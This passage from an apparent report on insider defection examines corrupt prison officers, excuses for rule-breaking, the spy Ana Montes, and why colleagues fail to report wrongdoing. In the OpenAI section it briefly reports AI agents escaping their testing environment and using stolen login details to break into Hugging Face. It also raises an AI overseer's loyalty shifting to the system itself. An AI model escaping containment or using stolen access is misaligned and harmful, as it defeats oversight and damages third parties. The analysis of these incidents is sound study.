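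The 2003 study divided the prisoners into three types. "Exploiters" looked for staff with troubles, did them favours that broke the rules, and used the breach as leverage. "Hell-raisers" wanted to cause trouble for the prison. "Heartbreakers" wanted a lasting romance, courted slowly and told nobody. Training staff to spot a confidence trick may not help with a heartbreaker, because an officer could correctly conclude that he was sincere and take that as a reason to start a relationship.

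Prisoners' accounts have their own bias. According to Cooke and colleagues, seducing a member of staff can raise a prisoner's standing with other prisoners. A prisoner who had been in love with a staff member might therefore prefer to say that he had been manipulating them.

### Are young women the main risk?

Marquart and his colleagues found that women, white employees and people without military experience were over-represented among the staff who broke the rules. Many later writers have repeated such findings, but many of the studies behind them used the same Texas prison data, and several share an author. Details also change in the retelling. Faulkner and Regehr describe the "Anglo" employees as English-speaking, though in Texas the word usually means white people who aren't Hispanic.

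Women's share of known cases is hard to interpret without knowing their share of the staff. Cooke and colleagues cite a 2009 Justice Department study in which women made up about 27 per cent of the federal prison workforce and 30 to 39 per cent of those accused of sexual abuse or misconduct. The accusation rate was therefore about 1.2 to 1.7 times as high for women as for men. The difference is real but modest, and because most prisoners are men, a heterosexual woman on the staff meets far more potential partners than a heterosexual man does. Age is hard to separate from inexperience, because new officers tend to be young.

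A survey of male prisoners that both reviews cite is an even less reliable guide to how common these relationships are. In it, 29 per cent reported kissing a female officer and 26 per cent having sex with one. Faulkner and Regehr present these as percentages of all the prisoners surveyed, but Cooke and colleagues present them as percentages of only those who had had a relationship with staff. If Cooke and colleagues are right, the share of all prisoners could be much smaller.

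Even an accurate comparison would not justify treating women as the problem. The Clinton officer who carried the meat to Matt was a man with 27 years' service. His long familiarity with prisoners attracted less suspicion than a love letter would have.

### Problems a guard cannot share

The American criminologist Donald Cressey developed an explanation that doesn't depend on sex or age. For *Other People's Money* (1953), he interviewed imprisoned embezzlers who had taken their jobs in good faith and later stolen from their employers. He concluded that each had a financial problem he felt unable to disclose, realised he could solve it secretly by misusing his position, and found a justification that let him keep seeing himself as trustworthy.

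Cressey called such a problem "non-shareable", and whether a problem is non-shareable depends on how the person sees it. One bookkeeper with a gambling debt tells his wife and borrows the money from her brother. Another with the same debt would rather steal than let his wife find out. Keeping the debt secret cuts him off from help, since almost anyone he told could suggest a better solution than theft.

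*Guards as Embezzlers* (Worley and Cheeseman, 2006) applies the idea to prison staff. A guard's secret problem may be a debt or a failing relationship, and a prisoner can offer to relieve either. The prisoner can also suggest the breach and give the guard a justification for it, whereas an embezzler generally has to think of the theft himself.

Prisoners are also well placed to discover the problem. Cooke and colleagues describe research on prisoners who had each seduced several members of staff. These prisoners listened to staff conversations while pretending not to be interested, and watched for officers who seemed fearful or behaved differently from the rest. Much of their advantage was time. If Harris spends 40 hours a week on the wing and ten minutes with his manager, the prisoners have 240 times as long to notice that he has stopped wearing his wedding ring. He will also try harder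 to seem cheerful in front of his manager, who has a say in his promotion.

Employers can make a problem harder to share. Faulkner and Regehr describe female officers whom male colleagues harassed and whose managers ignored their complaints or caused the harassment themselves. Some prisoners responded with sympathy. Officers may also avoid talking about their work outside the prison because other people find it distasteful, which makes them more dependent on colleagues who may be hostile. Goldsmith and colleagues add that admitting personal weakness goes against the culture of many prisons. They also cite McIlwain's study of misconduct among non-custodial staff in Queensland's prisons. McIlwain used the term "soft capture" for what happens when staff commit minor breaches, often out of kindness, and the workplace fails to notice or correct them.

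Cressey based his theory on what convicted thieves told him afterwards, and a secret burden makes a more sympathetic story than greed. In *Embezzlement Without Problems* (1974), the sociologist Gwynn Nettler described embezzlers who mostly didn't fit the theory and seemed to have acted from desire and opportunity. Extending the theory from money problems to loneliness also makes it easier to fit to any case. Most people have hidden a serious worry at some time without betraying anyone, so a non-shareable problem is a poor predictor of defection. The theory does suggest that making it safer for staff to mention their troubles early would be an inexpensive way to help.

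### Who is responsible?

Researchers disagree about how far to blame the staff. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen describe officers who let themselves be compromised by prisoners "adept at manipulating prison staff". Beck (2015), a statistician at the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, objects in *Staff Sexual Misconduct* that past research often concentrated on the prisoner's part and the employee's vulnerability. Beck argues that the employee's power over the prisoner makes sexual contact abusive even if the prisoner started it. An officer can influence a prisoner's privileges and disciplinary record, so the prisoner can't refuse as freely as he could outside prison. US federal law therefore doesn't accept a prisoner's consent as a defence.

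Beck used official records and large national surveys of people in adult prisons, jails and youth facilities. He found that women were over-represented among the staff responsible for sexual misconduct, and that their misconduct was often accompanied by offers of special privileges, protection, alcohol or drugs. This makes it harder to see these women only as victims of manipulation by prisoners. But Beck acknowledges that the surveys can't reveal motives. An officer who brought in alcohol might have been trading it for sex, giving it to a man she loved or yielding to a threat.

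Part of the disagreement comes from confusing explanation with blame. Vibe 107.6's *Leicestershire prison officer sentenced for starting relationship with Latvian Pablo Escobar* reported in August 2026 on an officer who was 19 when she began seeing a prisoner at HMP Fosse Way. The judge called her lonely and vulnerable and told her, "You were easy prey and easy pickings", but still jailed her. She had initiated contact with the prisoner 1,367 times in just over three months, or nearly 14 times a day, so she was hardly passive, even if he had set out to exploit her.

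The two views still lead to different training. A course about manipulative prisoners does little to stop an officer who is himself the predator, and it may teach staff to disbelieve a prisoner who reports such an officer. Beck's view is the better basis for discipline, because an officer who knows the rules is still responsible for breaking them, however skilfully someone manipulated him. But an employer who dismissed officers just for admitting that they had grown fond of a prisoner would teach them to hide it, as with small favours.

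### The Buckley Hall officers

In August 2026 a judge in Manchester jailed two officers from HMP Buckley Hall, a medium-security prison in Rochdale, over relationships with two brothers, Dil and Haq Nawaz, who were serving long sentences for leading a drugs gang. Jai Gascoyne received 16 months and Elle Walton 13 months, and the brothers each received another year. According to the WalesOnline court report *Prison guards sent Moonpig cards to dangerous drug-dealing inmates* (Bardsley and Care, 2026), the relationships did not become sexual and the officers did not smuggle contraband for the brothers.

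The brothers had arrived in April 2023, and both relationships began about nine months later, within a day of each other, according to the dates the women admitted. By then Gascoyne had worked at the prison for less than two and a half years and Walton for about one. Both had received training on corruption and on the consequences of becoming involved with prisoners. Walton had mentioned during a later course that wrongdoing could lead to prison, so she must have known the risk.

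The attachment seems to have grown largely by phone, and people can also become attached to a chatbot without meeting anyone. ROCU, the regional organised crime unit that investigated, counted 432 contacts between Gascoyne and Dil Nawaz over 48 days, with more than 159 hours of calls, or over three hours a day. In their messages they discussed marrying, and reasoned that the prison couldn't do anything and "it's not like she's bringing drugs in". They apparently saw smuggling drugs as the real offence and anything short of it as acceptable.

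But both brothers also admitted having a mobile phone in prison. Officers have a duty to report such phones, and Gascoyne and Walton must have known about the phones if they used them to talk to the brothers. They could therefore defect by keeping quiet, without carrying anything into the prison. Affection may not have been the only motive, because both women received money from the brothers' associates. Bardsley and Care don't give the amounts or say what the money was for.

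The two officers were friends outside work and called themselves "Mrs N" in messages. They could therefore confide in each other, but neither could report the other without risking exposure herself. When investigators searched Gascoyne's phone in 2024, they also found her messages to Walton.

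## Grievance, divided loyalty and conscience

The Buckley Hall officers broke the rules for two men they had become attached to. Other staff turn against an employer because they resent it, or because they believe they owe more loyalty to a country or a principle. Resentment usually builds up on the job, but a belief may predate the job, as it did for a Pentagon analyst who spied for Cuba.

### When an employer seems unfair

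Psychologists use the term "organisational justice" for how fairly employees think their employer treats them, and usually divide it into three parts. Distributive justice concerns what people get, such as pay, shifts and punishments. Procedural justice concerns how the employer decides who gets what. Interactional justice concerns how managers treat people during that process.

Suppose Harris has to work on Christmas Day for the third year running. He may think the shift itself is unfair, because two of his colleagues have never worked on Christmas. He may object that the manager drew up the rota without asking anybody. Or he may put up with both but resent the manager for laughing when he complained.

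A grievance like this can weaken his sense of duty. He may feel that the prison has broken its side of a bargain, so that skipping a search only makes things even. He may also stop believing that the people who write the rules care about what is right, and then follow them for little reason except the fear of getting caught. This is serious because a gatekeeper does much of his work unobserved. *Policing the pandemic*, a study of frontline police officers, notes that staff who think a procedure unfair tend to direct their resentment at the organisation. This may be how a quarrel about a rota affects the way Harris inspects parcels.

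Across workplaces in general, unfairness is linked to misconduct, but only weakly. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which harmful behaviour at work had an average correlation of −0.22 with procedural justice and −0.28 with distributive justice. Squaring these figures suggests that each kind of perceived fairness accounts for only about 5 to 8 per cent of the variation in this behaviour among employees.

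Boateng and Hsieh (2019), in *Misconduct Within the "Four Walls"*, looked for the same link among 169 officers at five prisons in Ghana. They compared three dimensions of organisational justice with the misconduct complaints each officer had received. Officers who thought the service distributed rewards fairly had lower odds of receiving a complaint, as did those who thought it treated them well. The third dimension, apparently procedural justice, did not significantly predict complaints. Their companion article, *Explaining Job Satisfaction and Commitment Among Prison Officers* (2019), based on a random survey of 200 officers, describes Ghana's officers as poorly paid and poorly housed, which gave many of them something to resent.

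The results fit the idea that unfair treatment leads to misconduct, but receiving a complaint may also lead an officer to see the service as unfair. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Complaints are also a poor measure of defection because they depend on somebody objecting, and a prisoner who may well complain about an officer who hits him has good reason to keep quiet about one who does him favours.

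### Disillusioned officers

Frow-Jones's study gives a fuller picture of resentment, though from fewer people. Her survey asked about 630 staff at two men's prisons to judge 17 imaginary incidents. Ninety replied, but 20 gave up after the first page, so she analysed 70 responses, or about 11 per cent of those invited. She also interviewed 15 people, all with more than three years' experience. At one prison, the officers' union at first told its members not to reply. Such a small group of volunteers can't represent the whole service, and the most disaffected staff may have ignored the survey.

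Several officers told Frow-Jones that governors cared more about statistics than about staff. One of them, Maurice, complained that when staff had restrained a prisoner for assaulting an officer, the governor would first ask whether the prisoner was all right. "The governor should be asking how their staff is doing," he said. A governor has good reason to ask about a restrained prisoner, but Maurice's complaint was about interactional justice, and a governor could answer much of it by also asking about the officer.

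Frow-Jones divides offenders into three types (predatory, disillusioned and unintentional), and grievance matters most to the disillusioned. Her interviewees thought that job advertisements attracted people who wanted to help the disadvantaged and had little idea of what prison work involved. After seven weeks of initial training, these recruits started a stressful and dangerous job in which they felt unappreciated. Some disillusioned officers never take a bribe but become what Frow-Jones calls "jobsworths", who do as little as possible and ignore rule-breaking because stepping in is too much trouble. A prisoner who only needs rule-breaking to be ignored may not have to corrupt these officers.

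Predatory offenders most clearly support the claim that people can defect without obvious irrationality, because they weigh money against risk from the start. The disillusioned type supports it too. An officer who concludes that he owes the service nothing, and later accepts money, can reason as well as he ever did, but from different premises. The unintentional type supports the claim less strongly, because a naive officer may not have thought about his first breach at all, although his later wish to hide it is easy to understand. Frow-Jones argues that all three types weigh rewards against punishments at some point and are "rational criminals" to that extent, but that their degree of rationality varies with the person and the situation.

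She doubts that this reasoning covers officers whom gangs have threatened, because fear may keep them from calculating. Yet one of her interviewees described a frightened officer who had grown up on the same housing estate as some of the prisoners. They knew where his family lived, and anyone there who went to the police could expect reprisals. He smuggled for the prisoners and went to prison for it. He may have been wrong to think that nobody could protect his family, but his fear gave him an understandable reason to smuggle.

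The survey's respondents were again guessing about dishonest colleagues. About 70 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that corrupt colleagues felt they had enough support from managers.

### How people excuse a breach

An officer can resent his employer and still think that officers ought to be honest. Gresham Sykes, whose study of New Jersey guards described their small compromises, later worked with David Matza on a similar puzzle about young offenders. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that most delinquents accept society's rules at least in part, since many feel guilty when someone catches them and admire people who are really honest. They break the rules with the help of justifications that stretch the excuses the law already allows, such as necessity or self-defence. Criminologists call these justifications neutralisations, because they neutralise the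 disapproval that would otherwise hold a person back. Sykes and Matza described five, and Harris could use any of them:

| Technique | What Harris might say |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "They left me alone with eighty men. What did they expect?" |
| Denial of injury | "It's only a phone. He rings his daughter on it." |
| Denial of the victim | "After the way this prison has treated me, it had it coming." |
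| Condemnation of the condemners | "The governor fiddles his figures, and he wants to lecture me about honesty?" |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "Doyle kept me out of hospital. I can't let him down." |

A grievance makes some of these excuses easier to believe. If Harris thinks the prison has cheated him, he can see it as a wrongdoer getting what it deserves, and if he despises his managers, their disapproval will trouble him less. Frow-Jones lists techniques that later researchers added, including the excuse that everyone else is doing it, which an officer on a lax wing could offer truthfully.

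One of Frow-Jones's imaginary incidents shows how staff can discount a victim. A prisoner punches a female officer, staff handcuff him, and another officer then punches him in the face and says, "Hurts, doesn't it". Staff at one prison ranked this the fifth most serious of the 17 incidents, but staff at the other, which had more violence and lower morale, ranked it twelfth. She suggests that officers who assault prisoners may tell themselves that the prisoner deserved it.

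Sykes and Matza believed that such excuses often come before the offence and make it possible, whereas people had usually thought that offenders made them up afterwards. They offered their view as a hypothesis and admitted that the research was "scattered and fragmentary".

Two studies published in 2014 followed young people over time and reached different conclusions about how attitudes and delinquency affect each other. *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) used data on 626 participants in the New Hampshire Youth Study and found some influence in both directions, but delinquent behaviour changed attitudes much more than the reverse. *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes, 2014) used data from a gang-prevention programme and found that young people fell into four stable groups from the ages of 12 to 16. The groups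 that accepted more excuses also offended more, and further analysis indicated that accepting excuses led to delinquency.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a teenager can disapprove of theft in general and still accept a particular excuse for it. The stable groups also suggest that some people make excuses more readily than others, whatever their situation. Neither study dealt with guards, or even adults, so the evidence doesn't establish that a guard's justification comes before his first breach.

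Whether the excuse comes before or after the defection matters less when somebody defects repeatedly. Harris may think of his excuse only after passing the first parcel, but he will have it ready for the second. After their relationships had begun, the Buckley Hall officers and the brothers told one another that nobody was smuggling drugs. That can't explain how the relationships began, but it may have helped them continue.

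Some defectors don't need an excuse, since a predatory officer may have no scruples to overcome. Frow-Jones also cites earlier work by Topalli on street criminals who had to justify being good, because the people around them expected crime. An officer whom a gang has placed in the prison service could be in much the same position and might feel guilty about searching a bag properly.

### Ana Montes and service to another cause

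Sykes and Matza contrasted delinquents with people who fully believe in what they are doing, such as conscientious objectors. Such people tend to feel indignant or see themselves as martyrs when punished, and show little guilt. Nearly half of the recent spies Herbig studied had divided loyalties. Ana Montes is one of the clearest American examples of someone who thought that spying was right.

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes while she was a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, after she had spoken against US actions in Nicaragua, according to Newser's *US Frees American Who Gave Secrets to Cuba*. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985 and became its senior analyst on Cuba. When she was arrested in September 2001, she had been working for the Cubans for 17 years, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. She must have been committed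 to them before the DIA hired her. Most of the offenders in the Defense Department study, by contrast, apparently took their jobs with no plan to steal.

Ana Montes gave Cuba the identities of four American spies, among other secrets, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Ana Montes, former U.S. analyst convicted of spying for Cuba, is released* (2023). She pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit espionage, was sentenced to 25 years and left prison in January 2023.

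Montes did not apologise at her sentencing. "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law," she told the court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Spy Gets 25 Years*. She called US policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair, and said she had felt morally obliged to help Cuba defend itself. In the text published as *Statement by Ana Belen Montes*, she argued that countries should love their neighbours as themselves, and that the United States had never treated Cuba that way.

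Prosecutors did not allege that Montes received more than nominal expenses, which supports her account of her motive, although a defendant has good reason to claim a noble one. Lapp, one of the investigators, says in OnCuba's *Heroes, moles and villains on the case of Ana Belén Montes* that Montes told them she would have been offended if the Cubans had offered to pay her for spying.

Montes's reasoning resembles what Sykes and Matza called an appeal to higher loyalties, though it differs partly in degree. The delinquents they described see a dilemma and regret that helping a friend means breaking a rule they respect, whereas Montes saw breaking the law as her duty. Reminding her of the rules would therefore have achieved little, because she knew them and had decided that something else mattered more.

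### Why ordinary safeguards miss a believer

Employers can make bribes less tempting by paying well, and can look for officers whose debts or spending suggest that somebody else is paying them. These measures were of little use against Montes. A higher salary would not have changed her opinion of American policy, and because she took no money, she had no unexplained income to detect.

Measures aimed at distress would have done no better. The critical pathway describes a person whose troubles build up until colleagues notice something wrong. That may fit a corrupt officer who is tired, indebted and frightened and does his job badly, but Montes's work was outstanding, and in 1997 she received a certificate of distinction from the head of American intelligence. ClearanceJobs argues that she worked hard to become a more valuable source. Each promotion gave her more to pass on, so she had every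 reason to do her job well, and her managers would have seen an employee they wanted to keep.

A believer may also have less reason to stop. A guard who smuggles for money may decide that he has enough, and one who acts from resentment may get a better manager, but Montes's reason for spying would last as long as the policy she objected to. The threat of prison may also deter a believer less, if she thinks her cause is worth going to prison for. Montes still took care to avoid detection, so she evidently wanted to stay out of prison. Checks that make discovery more likely can therefore limit what a believer dares to do, even if they can't make her loyal.

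OnCuba reports that the DIA had noticed Montes's views on US policy towards other countries and had some concern about her access to highly classified information. But many loyal people also disagree with their government, so an employer can't reliably identify believers by their opinions. Suppose that 100 of an agency's analysts strongly dislike their government's policy towards some country, and that one of them is a spy. Treating all 100 as suspects would mean investigating 99 loyal analysts along with the spy. It would also teach analysts to keep their disagreements to themselves, so the agency would hear less honest dissent and have more trouble noticing the next spy like Montes.

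The cause that divides a gatekeeper's loyalty could be a religion or a political movement as well as a foreign country. For somebody who oversees an AI system, it could be the interests of the system itself.

### Defection and principled disclosure

Sincerity doesn't turn spying into principled disclosure. Someone making a principled disclosure reveals a danger or an abuse to people who can judge or correct it, reveals only as much as that requires, and is prepared to defend the decision openly. Montes worked in secret for a foreign government for years, and the Americans she named had no chance to object. Someone could share her views on Cuba and still think she had betrayed those she named.

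At the other extreme, Harris sent his letter refusing to enforce the parcel rules to the governor, which makes his an easy case. Cases in between are harder, particularly when employees share information with an outsider whose work their employer says it supports. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became a public dispute of this kind in October 2026.

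On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The background was a security failure that OpenAI had disclosed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said a large group of its AI agents had got out of their testing environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

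OpenAI said in a post on X on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

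In an open letter published the day before, the researchers had denied mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained further. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

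In the letter, the three also said they worried that OpenAI's statements about the firings, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models.

Whether any of them defected depends partly on disputed facts. If Korbak reasonably thought his job allowed him to tell METR what he did, he may have made a mistake or misread a policy, but he did not knowingly act against his duty. If he knew that a clear rule forbade it, whether he defected depends on which duty came with his position.

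Suppose an evaluator knowingly breaks a confidentiality rule to give an outside investigator a fact the investigator needs. If her duty is to her employer, she has defected, however good her reasons. If her duty is to the safety task, she may have done what her position was for, and would have come closer to defecting by withholding the fact. If her duty is to the public, whether she defected depends on what people gained from the disclosure and what it put at risk, since the same message could expose a danger and reveal a weakness that thieves could exploit.

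OpenAI has a serious argument for protecting confidential information. A company that can't trust its safety staff with secrets may show them less, which would make them worse at their jobs, and keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is itself a safety task. But an employer that alone decides what is sensitive can also treat an embarrassing disclosure as a breach of trust. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a real rule while trying to do safety work, and an employer can punish the breach in good faith and still frighten others out of speaking.

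An employer could settle some of these conflicts of loyalty in advance by writing down what its evaluators may tell outside investigators such as METR, and who decides when the employer and the investigators disagree. Without such a rule, a researcher who is unsure what she may share can protect her job by telling the investigators less.

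## Why colleagues and managers fail to act

Guards who defect have often worried somebody beforehand, yet nobody stopped them. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 computer attacks, a set whose narrow scope Schneier criticised. About four-fifths of the saboteurs had caused concern before they attacked, nearly always at work. When somebody else knew what an insider was planning or doing, that person was usually a coworker.

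### The observer's choice

Suppose an officer named Reid works on the same wing as Harris. She has seen him talking to Doyle with the office door shut, and once saw him leave Doyle's cell after a very short search. Harris may be doing Doyle favours. But the door may have been shut because Doyle is suicidal or informing on other prisoners, and the search may have been short because Harris was in a hurry. If Reid reports him and is wrong, she has harmed a decent colleague whose help she may need in a fight next week. If she is right, the prison gets most of the benefit, and she still has to work with his friends.

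Reporting makes sense for Reid personally when

q × a × V > C

Here q is the chance that her suspicion is right, a is the chance that managers will act on it, V is how much she values stopping Harris's misconduct, and C is how much she minds the harm that reporting would do her. If she thinks q is 10 per cent and a is 50 per cent, V has to be more than 20 times C for reporting to be worthwhile. She would suffer much of that harm whether or not she is right. Staying silent is also a risk, since the prison service in England and Wales can discipline staff who fail to report corruption. But according to Frow-Jones, it opened only 43 to 93 investigations into such failures a year between 2019/20 and 2022/23, and none had led to a dismissal.

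Reid also has to get through five steps before she reports anything. Psychologists who study bystanders say a witness must notice an event, see it as a problem, take responsibility for it, decide what to do and then do it. If four-fifths of witnesses got through each step, only about a third would report. Taking responsibility is harder when several people have seen the same thing, because each can assume another will speak up.

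### MITRE's suspicious recruiter

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tested how many employees would report an approach from a suspicious stranger. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes the 2020 experiment, in which behavioural psychologists sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The messages appeared to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The psychologists based the three messages on ones real adversaries had used, and each took the approach further than the last.

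No more than 39 per cent of the 300 employees reported the messages to security. A later MITRE study, *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), puts the figure at 35 per cent, as does *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin from DCSA, the US agency that handles security clearances.

The psychologists invited people from both groups to an hour-long interview with a 109-item questionnaire. They found statistical differences in attitudes, intentions and behaviour between those who had reported and those who hadn't, but MITRE's public summary doesn't describe them. It lists several common explanations for silence that the team examined, including fear of retaliation and doubts about anonymity, but not which ones the results supported.

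Massey (2023), a risk director at MITRE, described a recruitment email that a foreign talent programme sent to 57 MITRE employees in March 2022. Fifty of them held security clearances, and 25 were experts in artificial intelligence. Only three reported the email, and they said it had clearly looked suspicious. Others said they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it. Recognising the danger may therefore partly explain why some employees reported the email and others didn't. But three people is a very small sample, and employees who recognised the danger and did nothing might have preferred to say they hadn't noticed the email.

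These results concern strangers, and deleting a stranger's message can feel like a sufficient refusal. Reporting a colleague is more painful, but a colleague's behaviour is harder to overlook than an email, so the rate for colleagues could be higher or lower than 39 per cent. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* cites a 2003 study by Wood and Marshall-Mies, which found that staff in classified workplaces underreported suspicious behaviour by coworkers and supervisors even though they were required to report it.

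### What prison staff say they would report

Frow-Jones asked her 70 respondents how serious each of her imaginary incidents was and whether they would report it. In general, the more serious they thought an incident was, the more willing they were to report it. The table gives the percentages who answered "definitely" at the two prisons, which she calls Beechfield and Chestnutwood:

| Incident | Definitely serious (Beechfield / Chestnutwood) | Would definitely report (Beechfield / Chestnutwood) |
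|---|---|---|
| Allowing extra time out for a shower | 29 / 13 | 32 / 5 |
| Accepting a chocolate bar | 42 / 33 | 19 / 21 |
| Confiding personal problems | 77 / 82 | 47 / 51 |
| Assaulting a prisoner | 94 / 90 | 81 / 80 |
| Passing a suspect package | 90 / 100 | 97 / 92 |

Confiding personal problems is the most revealing case, because Harris did this when his marriage was breaking up. About 80 per cent of respondents thought it was definitely serious, but only about half said they would definitely have reported it, and another fifth to a quarter said they probably would.

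People also find it easier to say they would report someone than to do it. Nearly all respondents (98.6 per cent) agreed they would file an intelligence report about wrongdoing, yet only 11.6 per cent believed that none of their colleagues turned a blind eye to corruption. Frow-Jones cites a study of police by Rothwell and Baldwin, which found that making reporting compulsory increased officers' intention to report but not how often they did.

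However, official figures show that staff in the prisons of England and Wales filed 98,062 corruption reports in 2023, which suggests that not everyone stays silent. The total includes false and unproven reports, and many could concern the same few people or minor matters. Frow-Jones had no access to the reports and couldn't explain why there were so many when her interviewees described such strong reasons to keep quiet.

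### Retaliation and the belief that nothing will happen

Only 41.5 per cent of Frow-Jones's respondents thought the prison service would protect them if they reported wrongdoing. One interviewee, Adrian, had reported a serious attack on a prisoner. Somebody broke into his locker, wrote threats on it, sent more threats to his home and vandalised his house and car. He told the governor and deputy governor, who did nothing, and the retaliation went on for several years until a new governor stepped in. Colleagues also made allegations against him, and he spent two and a half years under investigation. A false report is an effective form of revenge because it uses the prison's procedures and takes little effort or risk to file.

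Staff can leave their names off reports, but they may still be identified. Maurice, the officer who had complained about his governor, said an evening report carries a time stamp, and only about 15 officers are in the prison at that hour, with two or three on each unit. Anyone who sees the report can check the rota and work out who wrote it. A former security governor told Frow-Jones that he had tried to persuade staff the system was confidential, but they told him he was wrong. Their disbelief would have kept them quiet even if he was right.

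Many interviewees also believed managers would ignore a report. Adrian later tried the independent hotline and said nothing happened then either. Some managers probably do ignore reports, but a person who makes one can't always tell whether it was ignored. Investigators may be watching the suspect, or may have cleared him, and they can't announce either without breaching the confidentiality that staff want. An officer who hears nothing for six months may reasonably conclude she took a risk for nothing.

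Frow-Jones is cautious about blaming a "code of silence". One officer said she felt guilty reporting colleagues because there were so few of them and they needed to stick together. But a security manager thought that new staff often kept quiet because they didn't realise anyone had done anything wrong. Loyalty and ignorance need different remedies, because an officer who doesn't recognise a breach won't report it however safe the hotline is.

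### Why small breaches go unreported

Reporting a colleague over drugs may at least get him removed from the prison. Dave, a manager, pointed out that a colleague reported for minor misconduct usually keeps his job, so the person who reported him has to face him on the next shift. This makes it risky to report something as minor as the chocolate bar. Yet a manager could help most easily at this stage, before the officer has much to hide or a prisoner has much to threaten him with.

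Several interviewees said they would "have a word" with a colleague instead. This is often sensible, and it may be all a naive officer needs, but it leaves no record. If five colleagues each have a word with Harris about a different small thing, each may think it was a single lapse.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that one officer in 50 is corrupt and that each of five small signs is twice as common among corrupt officers as among honest ones. A colleague who sees one sign should put the chance that Harris is corrupt at about 4 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify a report. If the signs are independent, a manager who knew about all five should put it at about 40 per cent. Harris would still be more likely to be honest than corrupt, so the manager should make discreet inquiries and ask him how he is, rather than treat him as a criminal.

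### How lapses become normal

Shortcuts also go unreported because they seem to work. Suppose skipping a check has a one in 1,000 chance of letting something harmful through. An officer who skips it on 250 shifts in a year has about a 78 per cent chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of causing no harm. He may conclude from experience that the check was pointless, and his manager, who sees a wing that runs on time, may conclude the same.

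Frow-Jones describes how such drift becomes part of the organisation. Staff justify bending a rule because it helps the prison run smoothly and hurts nobody, and they eventually stop seeing it as wrongdoing. New officers then copy it, believing this is how people do the job. At the end of 2023, about 41 per cent of officers in the main uniformed grades had less than three years' service, so many of them had little experience of working any other way. Once the practice has spread, an officer who wants to report it has to accuse the whole shift, and probably herself.

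The failed cell checks before the 2015 escape from Clinton fit this pattern. According to the Daily Herald, the Inspector General's report found that the security lapses were longstanding and blamed chronic complacency among staff.

### Clinton after the reforms

Security lapses persisted in New York's prisons after the escape, which should have been a powerful lesson. The prisons had introduced new cameras, metal detectors, thermal detection, stricter rules for officers, and more frequent and thorough cell inspections, and the Inspector General commended officials for these reforms. But BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* describes another report she published in August 2018. Surprise inspections at four prisons, including Clinton, had found officers asleep on duty, unsecured confidential records, contraband in staff areas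 and unlocked basement doors.

At Clinton and one other prison, the inspectors found mattresses, blankets, alarm clocks and a hammock. An officer who brings in bedding has planned to sleep, rather than nodded off from illness or exhaustion, and evidently doesn't expect his colleagues to object. Other staff probably knew about some of this. The prisons suspended seven officers without pay, and several more faced discipline. The Inspector General blamed "some employees or small units". The inspections show that new equipment and a notorious failure hadn't changed habits everywhere, but they covered only four prisons and can't show how common the problem was elsewhere.

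The Inspector General had begun this inquiry because of another improper relationship at Clinton. Between May and September 2017, Denise Prell, a civilian employee in the tailor shop where Joyce Mitchell had worked, exchanged kisses and love letters with a prisoner. She brought him beef jerky, sweets and cash, and used a false name and a prepaid phone to avoid detection. The prison department had chosen her to advise the actress playing Mitchell in a television series about the escape. According to the Associated Press (2018), Prell pleaded guilty to official misconduct and other offences, and received a year in jail and $13,000 in fines and fees.

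Prell's case is partly a success. An officer noticed her behaving strangely in the tailor shop, and officials investigated and had her arrested within months. In Mitchell's case, an investigation before the escape had produced no result. The reforms may have made staff more alert or managers more willing to listen, though one case isn't enough to establish either.

### When managers make things worse

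Managers may also respond to a warning in a way that leaves the danger in place or increases it. In the sabotage study, 74 per cent of the insiders whose behaviour had caused concern had faced some consequence for it. This means that roughly 59 per cent of all the saboteurs had faced consequences before they attacked.

Sometimes managers deal with only part of the risk. Shaw and Sellers report that after Chelsea Manning had a violent episode and was facing discharge, the Army took away her weapon but left her with access to classified information. This reduced the danger to other soldiers but did not protect the files, most of which Manning had already leaked. In other cases, the people who need to act don't have the facts. Police records documented Aaron Alexis's psychiatric problems and risk of violence, but neither his employer nor the organisation responsible for his security clearance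 had seen them. Privacy rules and divisions between offices can make such gaps hard to close, even for a conscientious manager.

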